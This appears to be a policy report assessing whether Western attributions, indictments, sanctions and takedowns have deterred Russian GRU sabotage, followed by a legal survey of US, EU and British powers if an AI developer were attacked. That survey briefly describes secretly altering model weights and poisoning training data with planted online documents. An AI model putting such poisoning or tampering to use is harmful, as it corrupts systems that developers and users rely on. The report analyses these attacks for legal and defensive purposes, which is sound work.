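The border was already much quieter than before the war, when people crossed it more than four million times a year. They crossed about 760,000 times in 2026, according to UA.News' *Estonia closes all border crossings with Russia* (2026). Estonian police recorded about 307,000 of those crossings by Russian citizens, 175,000 by Estonians and 54,000 by Finns, whose own country closed its land border with Russia in 2023.

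Closing the border mainly hurts border towns such as Narva, where about 95% of residents speak Russian as their first language and many have family across the border. Transport companies, shops and hotels there lose customers, although the government expects little effect on the national economy. The mayor of Narva thought the separation of families and friends would matter more than the financial losses. Taro refused to make exceptions for humanitarian cases. The closure may also help Russian propaganda by giving people in Narva a real grievance against their own government.

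The order's legality is unsettled. The office of the chancellor of justice, an independent official who checks laws against the constitution, found that the order restricted citizens' rights too much and conflicted with EU law. Its lawyers objected that the government had relied on the general security situation instead of a specific threat, had made no exception for funerals or seriously ill relatives, and had set no end date. In ERR's *Government Office pushes back against justice chancellor on Russia border closure*, officials replied that they had specific threat assessments, that milder restrictions had not reduced the risk enough, and that people could still travel by air, sea or through other EU countries. The chancellor's opinion is not binding, but people affected can challenge the order in court.

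Kross, in *Constitution does not require keeping land border crossings open*, argued that a citizen's right to enter Estonia is not a right to use a particular crossing. He also pointed out that Finland had kept its border closed for years because pressure from migrants might return, even though there had been none recently. This is a good answer to the claim that a government must wait for an attack at the border itself, but he is less convincing on the lack of exceptions, since letting someone cross to attend a funeral would hardly have weakened the message to Moscow.

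### Recruits who never meet an officer

Expulsions and border closures work by keeping Russian officers away from the people they want to use, which matters less when officers can recruit online. An officer in Moscow can offer a job on Telegram, send instructions and arrange payment without a visa or a diplomatic post. KAPO warned Estonians about offers to photograph defence companies, a task that can look harmless to whoever accepts it.

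Defence24's *Estonia moves to close its border with Russia* (2026) reported that Estonian authorities had in recent years identified more than 50 people who agreed to work for Russian services, some of whom carried out sabotage for a few hundred euros. Czechia has seen the same method since it shrank the Russian embassy. In June 2024 a Colombian man tried to set fire to buses at a Prague depot. The Czech prime minister said Russia was probably behind it, and a court later sentenced the man to eight years in prison.

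Expulsions may even have encouraged the change, since a service with fewer officers abroad has more reason to hire strangers. These recruits are worse saboteurs. Mishkin and Chepiga escaped after an attack that killed two people and destroyed a depot, while the recruits at Milrem and Threod caused no lasting disruption and were in custody within days. Defence24's *Russia ordered arson attack on Milrem Robotics* (2026) reported that Estonia and its partners had detained more than 20 people over physical attacks for Russia since 2022. The GRU loses little from an arrest when it can hire a replacement, but a long sentence may discourage the next person who sees the offer.

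The companies provided much of their own protection. KAPO had warned the defence industry before the November attack, and Threod's guards stopped both attempts. Palloson said Russia was targeting about ten Estonian defence companies. The others could therefore act on the same warning without waiting for the government to expel anyone or close a road.

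## Did the GRU change its behaviour?

Western governments have named, charged and sanctioned GRU saboteurs for almost nine years, yet in November 2026 Estonia blamed the service for trying to burn down a drone factory. The measures did not end GRU sabotage. They may have reduced it or changed how the GRU carries it out, but those effects are much harder to detect.

### What would count as change

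The simplest sign of a change would be fewer destructive attacks. The GRU might also keep attacking Ukraine but spare the countries that had penalised it, or build malware that stays inside the network it targets. Any of these would suggest that commanders were taking Western reactions into account, as deterrence requires.

Other changes would suggest disruption, such as a unit replacing its servers more often, no longer sending officers abroad, or losing experienced people who no longer wanted the risk. Changes in method are hard to interpret, because a new technique may take time to adopt but also make the unit more effective. Greater use of proxies, such as criminals, hacktivists and hired strangers, is even more ambiguous, because it could mean that exposure had made the GRU's own officers less useful or only that outsiders cost little to hire.

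### Why it is hard to tell

When a general decides not to order an attack, there is no public evidence of it. Researchers can count only the attacks that victims noticed and somebody traced to the GRU. Investigators have become better at tracing attacks since 2015, so the count could stay steady even if the GRU were carrying out fewer of them.

Governments also tend to respond after unusually bad attacks, which are usually followed by milder ones whatever governments do. A comparison of the GRU's conduct before and after the response to NotPetya, its most costly cyberattack, will therefore probably show an improvement even if the response had no effect.

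The full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 makes the comparison harder still. It gave the GRU a much larger war to fight and far more targets, and it left Russia with less to lose. A travel ban or a frozen account had been a distinct penalty for hacking, but Western governments responded to the invasion by sanctioning much of the Russian economy, so listing one more officer added little. *The Attribution Dividend* (2024), published by the Berlin research institute SWP, concluded that confrontation with the main hostile states had "largely exhausted sanctions".

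An increase in sabotage after 2022 does not prove that the earlier measures had no effect, since a threat that works in peacetime can fail in war. *Holding cyber proxies to account* (Hakmeh et al., 2026) reports that Russia's cyber campaign against Ukraine has not had the strategic effects Moscow expected, but this does not show restraint, because an attacker can fail while trying as hard as it can. The most useful evidence comes from the four years before the invasion, when governments had begun to penalise the GRU and Russia's war in Ukraine was still limited.

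### Attacks, answers and the next attack

The table lists the main acts of GRU sabotage with the first public response to each. The numbers in brackets are months since the attack, except in the last column, where they are months since the first penalty.

| Attack | Unit | First Western attribution | First penalty | Unit's next known destructive act after the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vrbětice depots, October 2014 | 29155 | April 2021 (78) | Czech expulsions, April 2021 (78) | WhisperGate, January 2022 (9) |
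| Ukrainian power grid, December 2015 | 74455 | February 2020 (50) | EU sanctions, July 2020 (55) | Attempted power cut in Ukraine, April 2022 (21) |
| Kyiv power grid, December 2016 | 74455 | February 2020 (38) | EU sanctions, July 2020 (43) | The same attempt, April 2022 (21) |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | 74455 | February 2018 (8) | US sanctions, March 2018 (9) | Georgia, October 2019 (19) |
| Winter Olympics, February 2018 | 74455 | October 2020 (32) | US charges, October 2020 (32) | Attempted power cut in Ukraine, April 2022 (18) |
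| Georgia, October 2019 | 74455 | February 2020 (4) | US charges, October 2020 (12) | The same attempt, April 2022 (18) |
| WhisperGate, January 2022 | 29155 | May 2022 (4) | US charges, June 2024 (29) | Not publicly established |
| Threod Systems, November 2026 | None named | November 2026 (under 1) | Estonian border closure, November 2026 (under 1) | Second attempt on 30 November; Russian role not established |

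Unit 74455 carried out at least six more destructive attacks before any government penalised it for the first Ukrainian power cut. It struck Ukraine's finance ministry, Kyiv's power grid, the Winter Olympics and Georgia, and released NotPetya and BadRabbit. According to RUSI, the London defence institute, France did not publicly blame the GRU for cyberattacks until April 2025, ten years after the sabotage of the broadcaster TV5 Monde. Former officials told a RUSI taskforce that sanctions announced long after an incident may seem unconnected to the conduct they are meant to punish.

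The same dates are the best evidence that attacks became rarer. Governments and prosecutors blame Unit 74455 for six destructive attacks between December 2015 and February 2018, roughly one every four or five months. The best-known attributions include only one from then until the end of 2021, the attack on Georgia. The lull began the month governments blamed the Russian military for NotPetya.

The timing is consistent with deterrence, but one lull in one unit's attacks could have many causes. The unit had never attacked at regular intervals, and two of the six earlier attacks came in the same month. The evidence is also thinner towards the end of the period, because the 2020 indictment stops at October 2019 and no later public document describes the unit's work in as much detail.

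Unit 29155 did not pause in the same way. Its hackers released WhisperGate nine months after the Czech government exposed the unit over Vrbětice. Unit 26165 kept spying despite two American indictments and an EU listing. At most, the measures held back one unit's sabotage for a few years.

### Why no second NotPetya

The best argument for a lasting effect is that the GRU has not released another worm (malware that spreads by itself) on NotPetya's scale. Since governments accused Russia over NotPetya in February 2018, the unit's malware has spread less beyond its targets. A commander who wanted to keep hurting Ukraine without provoking the West again might have made this choice.

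The attacks became smaller before governments publicly attributed NotPetya, which makes it hard to credit their measures with the change. The unit behind NotPetya released BadRabbit in October 2017 and attacked the Winter Olympics on 9 February 2018, six days before the first official statements on NotPetya. Neither attack came near NotPetya's scale. Defenders of the measures can answer that the officers did not need an official statement to expect consequences, since NotPetya had cost Western companies more than a billion dollars and the Washington Post had reported in January 2018 that the CIA blamed the Russian military. If so, the officers were reacting to the damage and the outcry, and the statements and sanctions confirmed a decision they had already made.

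The GRU may have shown more restraint after NotPetya because the attack also damaged Russia. SWP's *Attribution* (2021), which examines five cyberattacks that led to EU sanctions, lists the Russian oil company Rosneft among NotPetya's victims. According to the same paper, nobody knows whether the GRU intended the worldwide damage. If the spread was an accident, deterrence isn't needed to explain why it hasn't happened again, because the officers had an obvious fault to correct. If the GRU meant to frighten companies away from Ukraine, its later restraint is more surprising and Western pressure becomes a more plausible cause. Russian losses cannot fully explain the restraint, though, because four months after NotPetya the unit released BadRabbit, which disrupted Russia's central bank.

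Better defences probably played some part. WannaCry, which North Korean hackers released in May 2017, infected about 230,000 computers in some 150 countries. NotPetya infected about 49,000 systems in 65 countries a few weeks later. Both used EternalBlue, a leaked American hacking tool that stopped working on each computer once its owner installed Microsoft's patch. No comparable worm has followed from North Korea or Russia. The two governments had different aims and different relations with the West, so the fact that both stopped suggests that an unusual technical opportunity had closed. But Western governments publicly blamed both countries, so deterrence could also explain why they stopped. NotPetya also spread using stolen passwords, which the patch did not prevent.

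From 2022 the war gave the GRU further reasons to avoid worms. The GRU wanted to cut power in particular places, sometimes alongside missile strikes, and a worm is hard to aim or time. A worm might also have wrecked Ukrainian networks that Russian intelligence was using to spy. These reasons cannot explain why the GRU avoided worms in the four years before the invasion.

Fear of NATO may have restrained the GRU during the war. SWP reports that some observers think NotPetya reached the legal threshold of an armed attack, which can justify self-defence. A second worm that crippled ports and hospitals across the alliance would have risked drawing its members into the war. If so, the West deterred the GRU through its military power rather than through arrest warrants or travel bans.

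The GRU's physical sabotage also suggests that it has no general fear of Western penalties. The EU accuses its officers of having a museum in Riga set on fire, and Estonia blames it for the attack on Threod. Both targets were in NATO countries, and fires can kill people. If the GRU had held back a worm because it feared indictments, it should have been at least as cautious about arson. Different departments may run the two kinds of operation, and their commanders may judge the risks differently, but the Western measures were aimed at the GRU as a whole.

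Western measures may be one of several reasons why there has been no second NotPetya, but they are probably a secondary one. The early drop in scale is the strongest evidence against giving them more credit.

### New methods, same officers

Exposure can make operations harder even if it does not stop them. *Persistent Enforcement* (Hinck and Maurer, 2020) suggests that hackers who fear identification may adopt much stricter security, which takes time and limits what they can attempt. The GRU has shown some signs of this, such as Unit 26165's later use of a neighbour's computer to reach a victim's Wi-Fi, though a unit that had never been publicly named might have done the same to get around the victim's login security.

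There is less evidence that the GRU lost staff as a result. Serebriakov reportedly rose to command Unit 74455 after governments exposed him, and RUSI's taskforce heard that Russian intelligence officers have sometimes won praise at home after Western governments named them. The losses could be larger than they appear, because outsiders would not see a capable graduate turn down a job so that he could keep travelling, or an officer quietly moved to a desk job.

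Exposure can also give the GRU new targets. Hinck and Maurer note that Russia responded to investigations of its doping programme and the Salisbury poisoning by hacking the investigators. They think pressure changed Russian behaviour by making its hacking more aggressive. This retaliation is a real drawback of public accusation, though it consisted of spying and leaking, mainly against sports officials and chemical weapons inspectors. None of the known sabotage attacks followed so directly from an accusation, except perhaps the one on the Winter Olympics, which American prosecutors called revenge for the doping ban.

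### Did exposure push the GRU towards proxies?

Critics sometimes argue that the measures only shifted the work to other people. Once its own officers were well known, the GRU turned to people Western governments had not yet identified.

Proxies help an intelligence service to hide. Hakmeh et al. describe a range of them, from criminal groups and companies to hacktivists and semi-independent hackers, and argue that this variety helps Russia deny involvement and evade sanctions. Chatham House's *Holding state-sponsored hackers and other cyber proxies to account*, an introduction to the same research, adds that some groups have links to services such as the GRU while others only share the Kremlin's aims. Neither publication shows that exposure led the GRU to use proxies, and it may have had other reasons for doing so.

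Russian intelligence also used criminals before the United States had charged any GRU officer with hacking. In March 2017, American prosecutors charged two FSB officers with using two criminals to break into Yahoo, in a campaign that began in 2014. Evgeniy Bogachev ran GameOver Zeus, a network of infected computers that he used to steal from banks and to collect information for Russian intelligence, until American investigators dismantled it in 2014. The GRU itself was already hiding behind an invented Romanian hacker and fake activists in 2016. All of this happened before the measures of 2018, so they cannot have caused it.

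The GRU's own officers and its proxies both became more active after 2022, which suggests that the GRU did not simply replace officers with proxies. Unit 74455 was still attacking Ukrainian organisations with wipers in 2025, while groups such as Cyber Army of Russia Reborn attacked Western targets. The war can explain both increases, because it created more work than the GRU's own staff could do and gave patriotic volunteers a reason to join in.

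The argument is more convincing for physical sabotage, where the GRU appears to have switched from sending trained officers, as at Vrbětice, to hiring local people, as in Estonia. Exposure had made sending officers riskier, but the war had also made travel from Russia harder for everyone, and it is impossible to say how much each contributed to the change.

American charges have coincided with a shift of this kind before. In 2014 prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers with commercial espionage. Chinese commercial espionage fell and later recovered, and some researchers linked the recovery to the work moving from the army to the civilian Ministry of State Security. A Russian equivalent would be the FSB taking over sabotage from the GRU. The attack on Poland's energy system in December 2025 fits that pattern, since nobody had publicly tied the FSB group to a destructive attack before.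 But one attack is weak evidence, and the GRU's Unit 74455 had used wipers in Ukraine only three months earlier.

Even if exposure did encourage the use of proxies, it could still be useful, because the police can sometimes arrest them. The hacker Karim Baratov, one of the two criminals in the Yahoo case, lived in Canada, which extradited him to the United States, where a court sentenced him to five years in prison. The FSB officers he had worked for stayed in Russia. But a service can recruit far more strangers than it can train officers, so attacks may become weaker but more numerous.

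### What researchers have found

Researchers mostly agree that criminal charges and sanctions have not stopped state hackers, but their methods are better suited to explaining these measures than to testing whether they work. The closest to a systematic study is by Hinck and Maurer, who collected 24 sets of American charges against 93 people linked to hacking or influence campaigns by five states, and compared the cases country by country. Police had arrested only 6% of the accused. Hinck and Maurer conclude from this record that charges do not seem to harm hostile states enough to make them stop.

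They are particularly doubtful that public shaming will influence Russia. They see more value in charges that lead to the arrest of a proxy or support an operation against hackers' equipment, and compare the work to the fight against organised crime, where the police keep up constant pressure without expecting to finish. They also cite an experiment in Israeli day-care centres, in which a fine for collecting children late led more parents to come late, apparently because they treated it as a price worth paying. A GRU commander who can predict that his next attack will bring a few travel bans several years later may see those bans the same way.

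Their study ends before the United States charged six Sandworm officers, and they call the lack of charges over NotPetya puzzling. It also covers only cases that prosecutors brought, with no comparison group of hackers whom the United States identified but did not charge.

Goldsmith and Williams (2018) are much harsher in *The Failure of the United States’ Chinese-Hacking Indictment Strategy*. They compared the public record of Chinese hacking with the stated aims of American charges and called the strategy "a magnificent failure". The main evidence against this view was a September 2015 agreement in which China's president, Xi Jinping, promised not to steal commercial secrets by hacking, after which several sources reported less theft. Goldsmith and Williams attribute most of the reported fall to better concealment and to Xi's campaign against officials who hacked for private gain, and note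 that later indictments described thefts committed after the promise. They concede that secret American operations might have had effects they could not see.

They also argue that charges can do harm, because a government that announces a huge loss and then does little in response shows every other country that it cannot defend itself. That criticism fits the first American response to NotPetya fairly well, since the Treasury's sanctions mostly repeated older ones. It fits later cases less well, because governments increasingly combined their accusations with new sanctions and technical advice. The comparison with China also has limits. Commercial theft brought China billions of dollars in benefits, while the GRU's sabotage mainly serves political and military aims. A penalty too small to outweigh China's commercial gains might or might not outweigh what the GRU gains from sabotage.

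SWP's 2021 study of EU sanctions reconstructs how officials identified the attackers in five cases and when the EU responded. It expressly does not assess whether the sanctions affected their targets, so its criticisms don't prove that the sanctions failed. It does give reasons to expect a weak effect. Only six of the 27 member states issued their own public statements backing the 2020 sanctions against Russia, and some officers were already under the same restrictions on other grounds.

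The study's most useful point is that if a unit expects roughly the same penalty for spying as for destruction, the penalty gives it no reason to choose spying. The EU froze assets over both the attempted hack of the OPCW, which caused no damage, and NotPetya, which caused billions of dollars of damage. A government that mainly wants to prevent sabotage would need to reserve its heaviest measures for sabotage.

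Egloff and Smeets's framework helps explain why governments accuse a state or stay silent, but it does not measure what the accused state does next.

RUSI's findings come from a single meeting in September 2025, where current and former officials from Britain, the United States and the EU spoke alongside researchers and security companies. The institute did not attribute remarks to individuals, so readers cannot check who said what or on what evidence. Many participants had worked on the policies under discussion and had some interest in defending them, which makes their main concession more credible. They agreed that asset freezes and travel bans are unlikely to deter foreign intelligence officers. They thought contractors, technology suppliers and cryptocurrency businesses were more vulnerable. Their clearest examples of damage did not involve Russian military units. The ransomware gang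 LockBit lost the trust of its criminal partners after the police exposed it, and North Korean thieves struggle to turn stolen cryptocurrency into cash.

In a broader review, *Rethinking cyber deterrence in a multipolar world*, Hurel and Mott (2025) also wrote that it remained unclear whether deterrence had reduced the frequency, scale or severity of attacks. RUSI published the paper, which relies on a rapid review of existing evidence and consultations with experts and leaves detailed case studies to a second paper.

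The most recent figures do not show whether the GRU changed its behaviour. *Cyber Activity Balance 2025*, by Bendiek, Hemmelskamp and Rottinger, uses the EuRepoC database of cyber incidents, which records 211 operations against EU countries in 2024 and 179 in 2025, a fall of 15%. Over the same period, the number of EU targets affected rose from 357 to 388, because single attacks increasingly hit several organisations at once. Operations against the rest of the world fell by nearly 18%, slightly more than in the EU, so the figures give no sign that the EU's sanctions gave it extra protection. The database also covers all attackers, so a change in Chinese or criminal hacking could easily hide a change in the GRU's.

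A better test would count each GRU unit's destructive operations before and after governments exposed it, and compare the change with that in similar units that nobody had named at the time. None of these works does this. Even a careful test might prove little, because there are three main units and a dozen or so well-documented attacks, and a war falls in the middle of the period.

### Aims other than deterrence

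Defenders of the measures reply that critics are judging them by the wrong standard. John Carlin, a former head of the US Justice Department's National Security Division, accepted that criminal action alone would not solve state hacking, but said this "was never the strategy", according to FCW's *DOJ official says 'name and shame' is one piece of the puzzle* (2019). Bund (2020) gave a similar answer to Goldsmith and Williams in *Evolutions in the U.S. Chinese-Hacking Indictment Strategy*, arguing that American charges had come to serve several aims, with audiences well beyond China's leaders.

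Victims are one of those audiences. American banks pressed the government for a public response after Iranian hackers flooded their websites with traffic between 2011 and 2013, and Hinck and Maurer see the 2016 charges largely as an answer to that pressure. They also note that a company can avoid awkward questions about its own security once a government publicly blames a foreign state for the attack. Other charges helped settle arguments among security researchers, some of whom had doubted official claims made without evidence.

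The measures are also meant to influence allies, and they have had more success there. More governments are now willing to accuse other states of hacking. In 2025, France publicly accused the GRU for the first time, and Czechia and Singapore each blamed hacking groups linked to China. RUSI's taskforce saw this as a sign that naming attackers was becoming normal. Wider acceptance of the practice makes joint sanctions easier to arrange, but it isn't evidence of whether the GRU cares about being named.

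The defenders' reply is partly fair, but governments did promise deterrence. The American cyber strategy of 2018 described law enforcement as, among other things, a way to deter malicious activity. The Dutch defence minister said that year that she wanted the GRU to stop. When deterrence fails, officials cannot defend a measure just by citing whichever other aim has gone better, because then no measure could be judged a failure.

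RUSI recommends that governments say in advance which behaviour each set of sanctions is meant to change. Disruption would be easier to check than deterrence, since officials could publish how much money they had frozen and how many suppliers had cut off a sanctioned customer. The EU has released very little such information, and several experts on the taskforce saw little evidence that the EU's cyber sanctions had caused significant financial disruption.

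## Legal powers if an AI developer were sabotaged

The GRU is not publicly known to have sabotaged a Western AI developer. If it did, governments could charge and sanction the officers responsible under existing laws. Most of these laws depend on what the attackers did and whom they worked for, not on the victim's industry. The harder cases are physical attacks, which cyber laws do not cover, and attacks on computers in another country.

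An AI developer often trains its models on chips rented from a cloud provider, in a building that may belong to a third company. One attack could therefore have several victims, possibly in different countries. Saboteurs could delete data, burn the building down, or secretly alter a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it behaves.

### Criminal charges in the United States

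Section 1030, the computer-crime statute used against GRU officers since 2018, makes it a crime to intentionally damage a "protected computer" without authorisation by sending a program, information, code or command. That term covers any computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce, including one abroad if its use affects American commerce. A training cluster in Texas plainly qualifies, and an American developer's cluster in Norway probably does too.

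The statute defines damage as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information, so prosecutors do not have to show that hardware was broken. Deleting a model's weights impairs their availability, and altering them impairs their integrity. If the weights were altered, the developer would first have to prove that somebody had tampered with the model and that it had not simply trained badly, which would be difficult.

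The damage offence normally carries up to ten years in prison if the attack causes one of several listed harms. One is a loss of at least $5,000, which prosecutors alleged over NotPetya and which any serious attack on a training cluster would cause within minutes. Another is damage to a computer used by or for the American government in national defence or security, which could apply to a developer with military contracts. If the attacker knowingly or recklessly causes a death, the maximum sentence is life.

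The offence covers data poisoning less clearly. Without breaking into anything, a GRU officer could publish misleading documents online, hoping that a developer's software would collect them as training material and make the model behave badly. The offence does not require a break-in, and it covers sending "information" as well as code, so prosecutors could try to charge him. But they would have to prove that he meant to damage a computer system. A defence lawyer would reply that the developer chose to collect the documents, and that publishing falsehoods is propaganda.

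Prosecutors would charge someone who set fire to a data centre under section 844(i) of the federal criminal code, because the damage offence does not cover arson either. Section 844(i) punishes arson and bombing of property used in interstate commerce with five to 20 years in prison. It also covers attempts, so it would apply to an attempt like the one at the Estonian drone maker Threod, where the attackers failed to start a fire.

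If the GRU sabotaged an American developer, prosecutors would have an American victim, which they lacked in the WhisperGate case. Officers in Moscow would still be just as hard to arrest, so charges would be most effective against a local recruit or an employee of the developer working for the GRU.

### American cyber sanctions

Executive Order 13694, issued in 2015, lets the US Treasury freeze the assets of people behind cyberattacks from abroad. The current criteria, most of which date from January 2025, appear in the White House's *Taking Additional Steps With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2025). The Treasury must find that the activity involved one of six kinds of conduct, and that it is reasonably likely to threaten, or has materially contributed to a threat to, American national security, foreign policy, economic health or financial stability.

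Two of the six concern critical infrastructure, but the Treasury would not need them. A third covers "causing a disruption to the availability of a computer" or compromising the integrity of the information stored on it, whoever owns the machine. This would include both a wiper attack on a developer and tampering with the developer's model weights. A fourth covers ransomware attacks, including those on American companies, which would be useful if the GRU again disguised a wiper as ransomware.

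Officials would have to explain why harm to one company threatened the country. That would be easy if the company were a leading developer whose models government departments and banks use every day, and harder if it were a start-up with a dozen customers. The January 2025 amendment lowered the threshold by removing the original order's limit to "significant" events, according to Congressional Research Service's *Changes to National Cyber Policy in the Trump Administration*. But the Treasury must still find a significant threat before it can sanction someone only for breaking in or trying to. The order therefore sets a lower bar for sabotage than for an intrusion that damages nothing. The EU failed to make this distinction when it imposed penalties for the OPCW hack and NotPetya.

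The order also covers failed attempts, suppliers who gave material help, and the leaders of any organisation involved. The Treasury could use it against a GRU general or a hosting company as readily as against the officer who did the hacking.

The Treasury cannot use the sanctions order against an American insider, because *Executive Order 14306* changed its wording from "any person" to "any foreign person" in June 2025. If the GRU paid an American engineer to corrupt a model, the Treasury could sanction the officers who directed him, but only prosecutors could act against the engineer.

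A recent theft case similarly led to the prosecution of one party and sanctions on another. Peter Williams, a former executive of the defence contractor L3Harris, pleaded guilty in 2025 to stealing trade secrets. He had sold at least eight components of hacking tools to a Russian broker, for $1.3 million according to Pitas and Psaledakis (2026). In February 2026 the United States sanctioned the broker. The case is closer to the theft of model weights than to their destruction, but it shows that an attack on a single technology company can lead to both measures.

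The order depends on a national emergency that lapses unless the president renews it every year. The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026) extended it for a year from 1 April 2026.

### Sanctions aimed at Russia

Two older US sanctions powers aimed at Russia would also apply. Executive Order 14024, from April 2021, covers malicious cyber activity on behalf of the Russian government, and more generally activity that undermines the security of the United States or its allies. Because the second category does not mention computers, the Treasury could use it against officers who organised an arson attack on a data centre. The Countering America's Adversaries Through Sanctions Act of 2017 requires the president to sanction people who knowingly carry out significant attacks for Russia on the cybersecurity of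 "any person", which in law includes a company.

A newer law, the Lindsey O. Graham Sanctioning Russia and Iran Act, adds less than its publicity suggests. President Trump signed it on 18 September 2026 (Ruthven, 2026, *Trump signs Lindsey Graham Russia-Iran sanctions bill into law*). CBS News' *Trump signs Russia sanctions bill championed by Lindsey Graham* describes sanctions on Vladimir Putin, Russian officials, oligarchs and banks, and tariffs of up to 100% on the largest buyers of Russian oil and gas.

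As introduced in July, the U.S. Senate's *Lindsey O. Graham Sanctioning Russia Act of 2026* (2026) requires the president to sanction a list of officials that includes the GRU's director. It also covers anyone who, for Russia's benefit, undermines the security of the United States or an ally, wording close to that of the 2021 order. An attack on an AI developer in California or Paris could qualify. The bill's definition of critical infrastructure includes information technology, but only "with respect to Ukraine". Congress amended the bill before passing it, so a lawyer would have to check these provisions against the final Act.

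The July bill could have more effect on the GRU's suppliers. It directs the president to sanction any foreign person who knowingly conducts a significant transaction with the Russian armed forces, which it defines to include the GRU, the government's "cyber actors" and their proxies. "Knowingly" also covers people who should have known. A hosting company in a third country that rented servers to a suspicious Russian customer would therefore face more legal risk than under the EU's rules, which protect a supplier with no reasonable cause to suspect a breach.

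In Hughes Hubbard's *Jeremy Paner Analyzes the Lindsey O. Graham Sanctioning Russia and Iran Act*, Paner, a sanctions lawyer, says the law's sanctions powers duplicate existing ones. The law firm Steptoe points out that the bill bases its sanctions on the same emergency-powers statute as earlier ones, gives the president discretion over when to impose them, and allows waivers.

The bill makes it harder for a president to lift sanctions. According to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that welcomed this change, it would keep existing designations in force until Russia ceases hostilities and signs a peace agreement that Ukraine accepts. That makes the sanctions a poorer tool against sabotage, because a GRU commander who left AI companies alone would get no relief while the war continued. The Act expires five years after it became law, except for one provision on Iran, according to the Congressional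 Research Service's *Tariff Authorities in the Lindsey O. Graham Sanctioning Russia and Iran Act* (2026).

### Is an AI developer critical infrastructure?

The 2015 sanctions order takes its list of critical infrastructure sectors from a 2013 presidential directive. The 16 sectors include information technology but not AI. A large cloud provider easily fits the information technology sector. A company that sells access to its models over the internet has a good claim to belong to it, and a company that only does research has a weaker one.

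Whether an AI developer counts as critical infrastructure hardly matters for charges and sanctions, since American officials can bring both without settling the question. It matters more in diplomacy. In 2015 the members of the United Nations endorsed a set of voluntary norms for cyberspace, including one against intentionally damaging critical infrastructure that serves the public. Each state decides which of its own infrastructure is critical. A government that had publicly designated leading AI developers as critical infrastructure before an attack could accuse Russia of breaking a commitment it had accepted. If the government designated them only afterwards, Russia could say that the designation had been made up to support the accusation.

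In September 2024 Britain designated data centres as critical national infrastructure, alongside energy and water. The designation entitles them to more government help in preparing for and recovering from attacks. It did not cover companies that develop AI models, and it created no new power to punish an attacker.

One argument against adding more names is that if officials call most of the technology industry critical, the GRU will have little idea which targets would bring the harshest response. A short list of the largest training sites and the developers that run them would be a clearer warning, although it would also identify targets for the GRU.

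### European Union listings

The developer's status matters more under the EU's 2019 cyber sanctions regime, which protects particular kinds of system. These include systems related to services needed for essential economic activities in several named sectors, including digital infrastructure. The sanctions laws do not define "digital infrastructure". The best guide is NIS2, the EU's 2022 cybersecurity directive, which lists cloud providers and data centre services under that heading.

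NIS2 does not treat a data centre that a company runs for its own use as a data centre service. A developer that rents chips would therefore be better covered, through its cloud provider, than one that built a private cluster. This is odd, since the private cluster may be the more valuable target.

Ministers could still bring an attack on an AI developer within the regime in two ways. If the victim were Mistral, a model developer based in Paris, they could use the regime's catch-all for sectors essential to a member state. If the attack interrupted a service that hospitals or banks relied on, the harm to those customers might also be enough.

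Most leading developers are American, and their largest clusters are mostly outside the EU, so the EU would have to rely on its power to impose sanctions over attacks on "third countries", which literally means states. It has already treated an attack on companies as an attack on a country, when it imposed sanctions over the Ukrainian power cuts, because the computers attacked belonged to electricity companies. Ministers would find it harder to treat a deleted training run in Virginia as an attack on the United States, since it would not affect everybody in a region as a power cut does. They would be more likely to agree to sanctions if the US government had already blamed Russia and asked for support.

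The EU's 2024 hybrid-threats regime would suit an attack by the GRU better. It covers arson as well as hacking, extends to conduct that threatens the security of countries outside the Union, and would not require ministers to decide whether a private computing cluster was digital infrastructure. It does require them to blame the Russian government, which is a bigger political step but should not be difficult once they accept that GRU officers ordered the attack.

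### British sanctions and the sabotage offence

Britain's cyber sanctions regulations of 2020 let a minister sanction people involved in unauthorised interference with a computer system or its data if the activity undermines the security or prosperity of Britain or any other country, or causes economic loss to those affected. The regulations have no list of protected systems, so they cover sabotage of an AI developer in London or San Francisco. A British minister is therefore freer to act than the US Treasury, which must identify a threat to the United States, or the EU's ministers.

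Britain can also prosecute sabotage for a foreign power under section 18 of the National Security Act 2023, which carries a maximum sentence of life in prison. Prosecutors must show that the person intentionally or recklessly damaged an asset, for a purpose they knew or should have known was harmful to the country's safety or interests. Under the Act, assets include electronic systems and information, and damage includes a loss of reliability, so a recruit could face this charge for subtly corrupting a model as well as for burning down the developer's building.

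### Taking the GRU's tools away

The GRU often breaks into poorly protected routers in homes and small offices, then uses them to hide where its traffic comes from or to spy on whoever is connected. Since 2018, American authorities have obtained court orders to take four such networks away from it, at least in part.

| Announced | Network | What US authorities did | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
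| May 2018 | VPNFilter, about 500,000 devices worldwide | Seized a web address the infected devices used to reach their operators | Owners had to restart and update their devices |
| April 2022 | Cyclops Blink, thousands of devices | Removed malware from the devices that controlled the network | Other devices stayed open to attack until their owners secured them |
| February 2024 | Hundreds of home and office routers | Deleted malicious files and blocked remote access | Owners still had to change weak passwords |
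| April 2026 | TP-Link routers in more than 23 American states | Restored settings and closed the GRU's way in | Routers in other countries |

The FBI needs a search and seizure warrant to search hijacked routers remotely. It must show a judge probable cause that somebody has committed a crime, usually under section 1030, and that the devices contain evidence of the crime or were used to commit it. Since December 2016, Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure has allowed one judge to approve remote searches of damaged computers in five or more districts. Before then, a judge could generally authorise searches only within their own district, so agents might have needed a separate warrant for each district with a hijacked router.

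The owners of these routers have done nothing wrong, and changing the settings on their property stretches the ordinary idea of a search, so prosecutors have kept the changes small and reversible. In the 2026 case, which the FBI called Operation Masquerade, agents tested their commands on the affected router models beforehand and did not collect users' content. Owners could undo the changes with a factory reset, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Conducts Court-Authorized Disruption of DNS Hijacking Network*. The FBI also worked with internet providers to tell people what it had done.

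These operations work purely by removing something the GRU was using, so they do not depend on deterring its officers. A judge can approve one within days, without the vote by 27 governments that EU sanctions require. Investigators also do not need to name the right unit for an operation to work. In 2018 the Justice Department connected VPNFilter to Unit 26165's hackers, but British and American agencies later attributed it to Unit 74455. The seizure still disrupted the network, whereas a sanction based on the same evidence would have punished the wrong officers.

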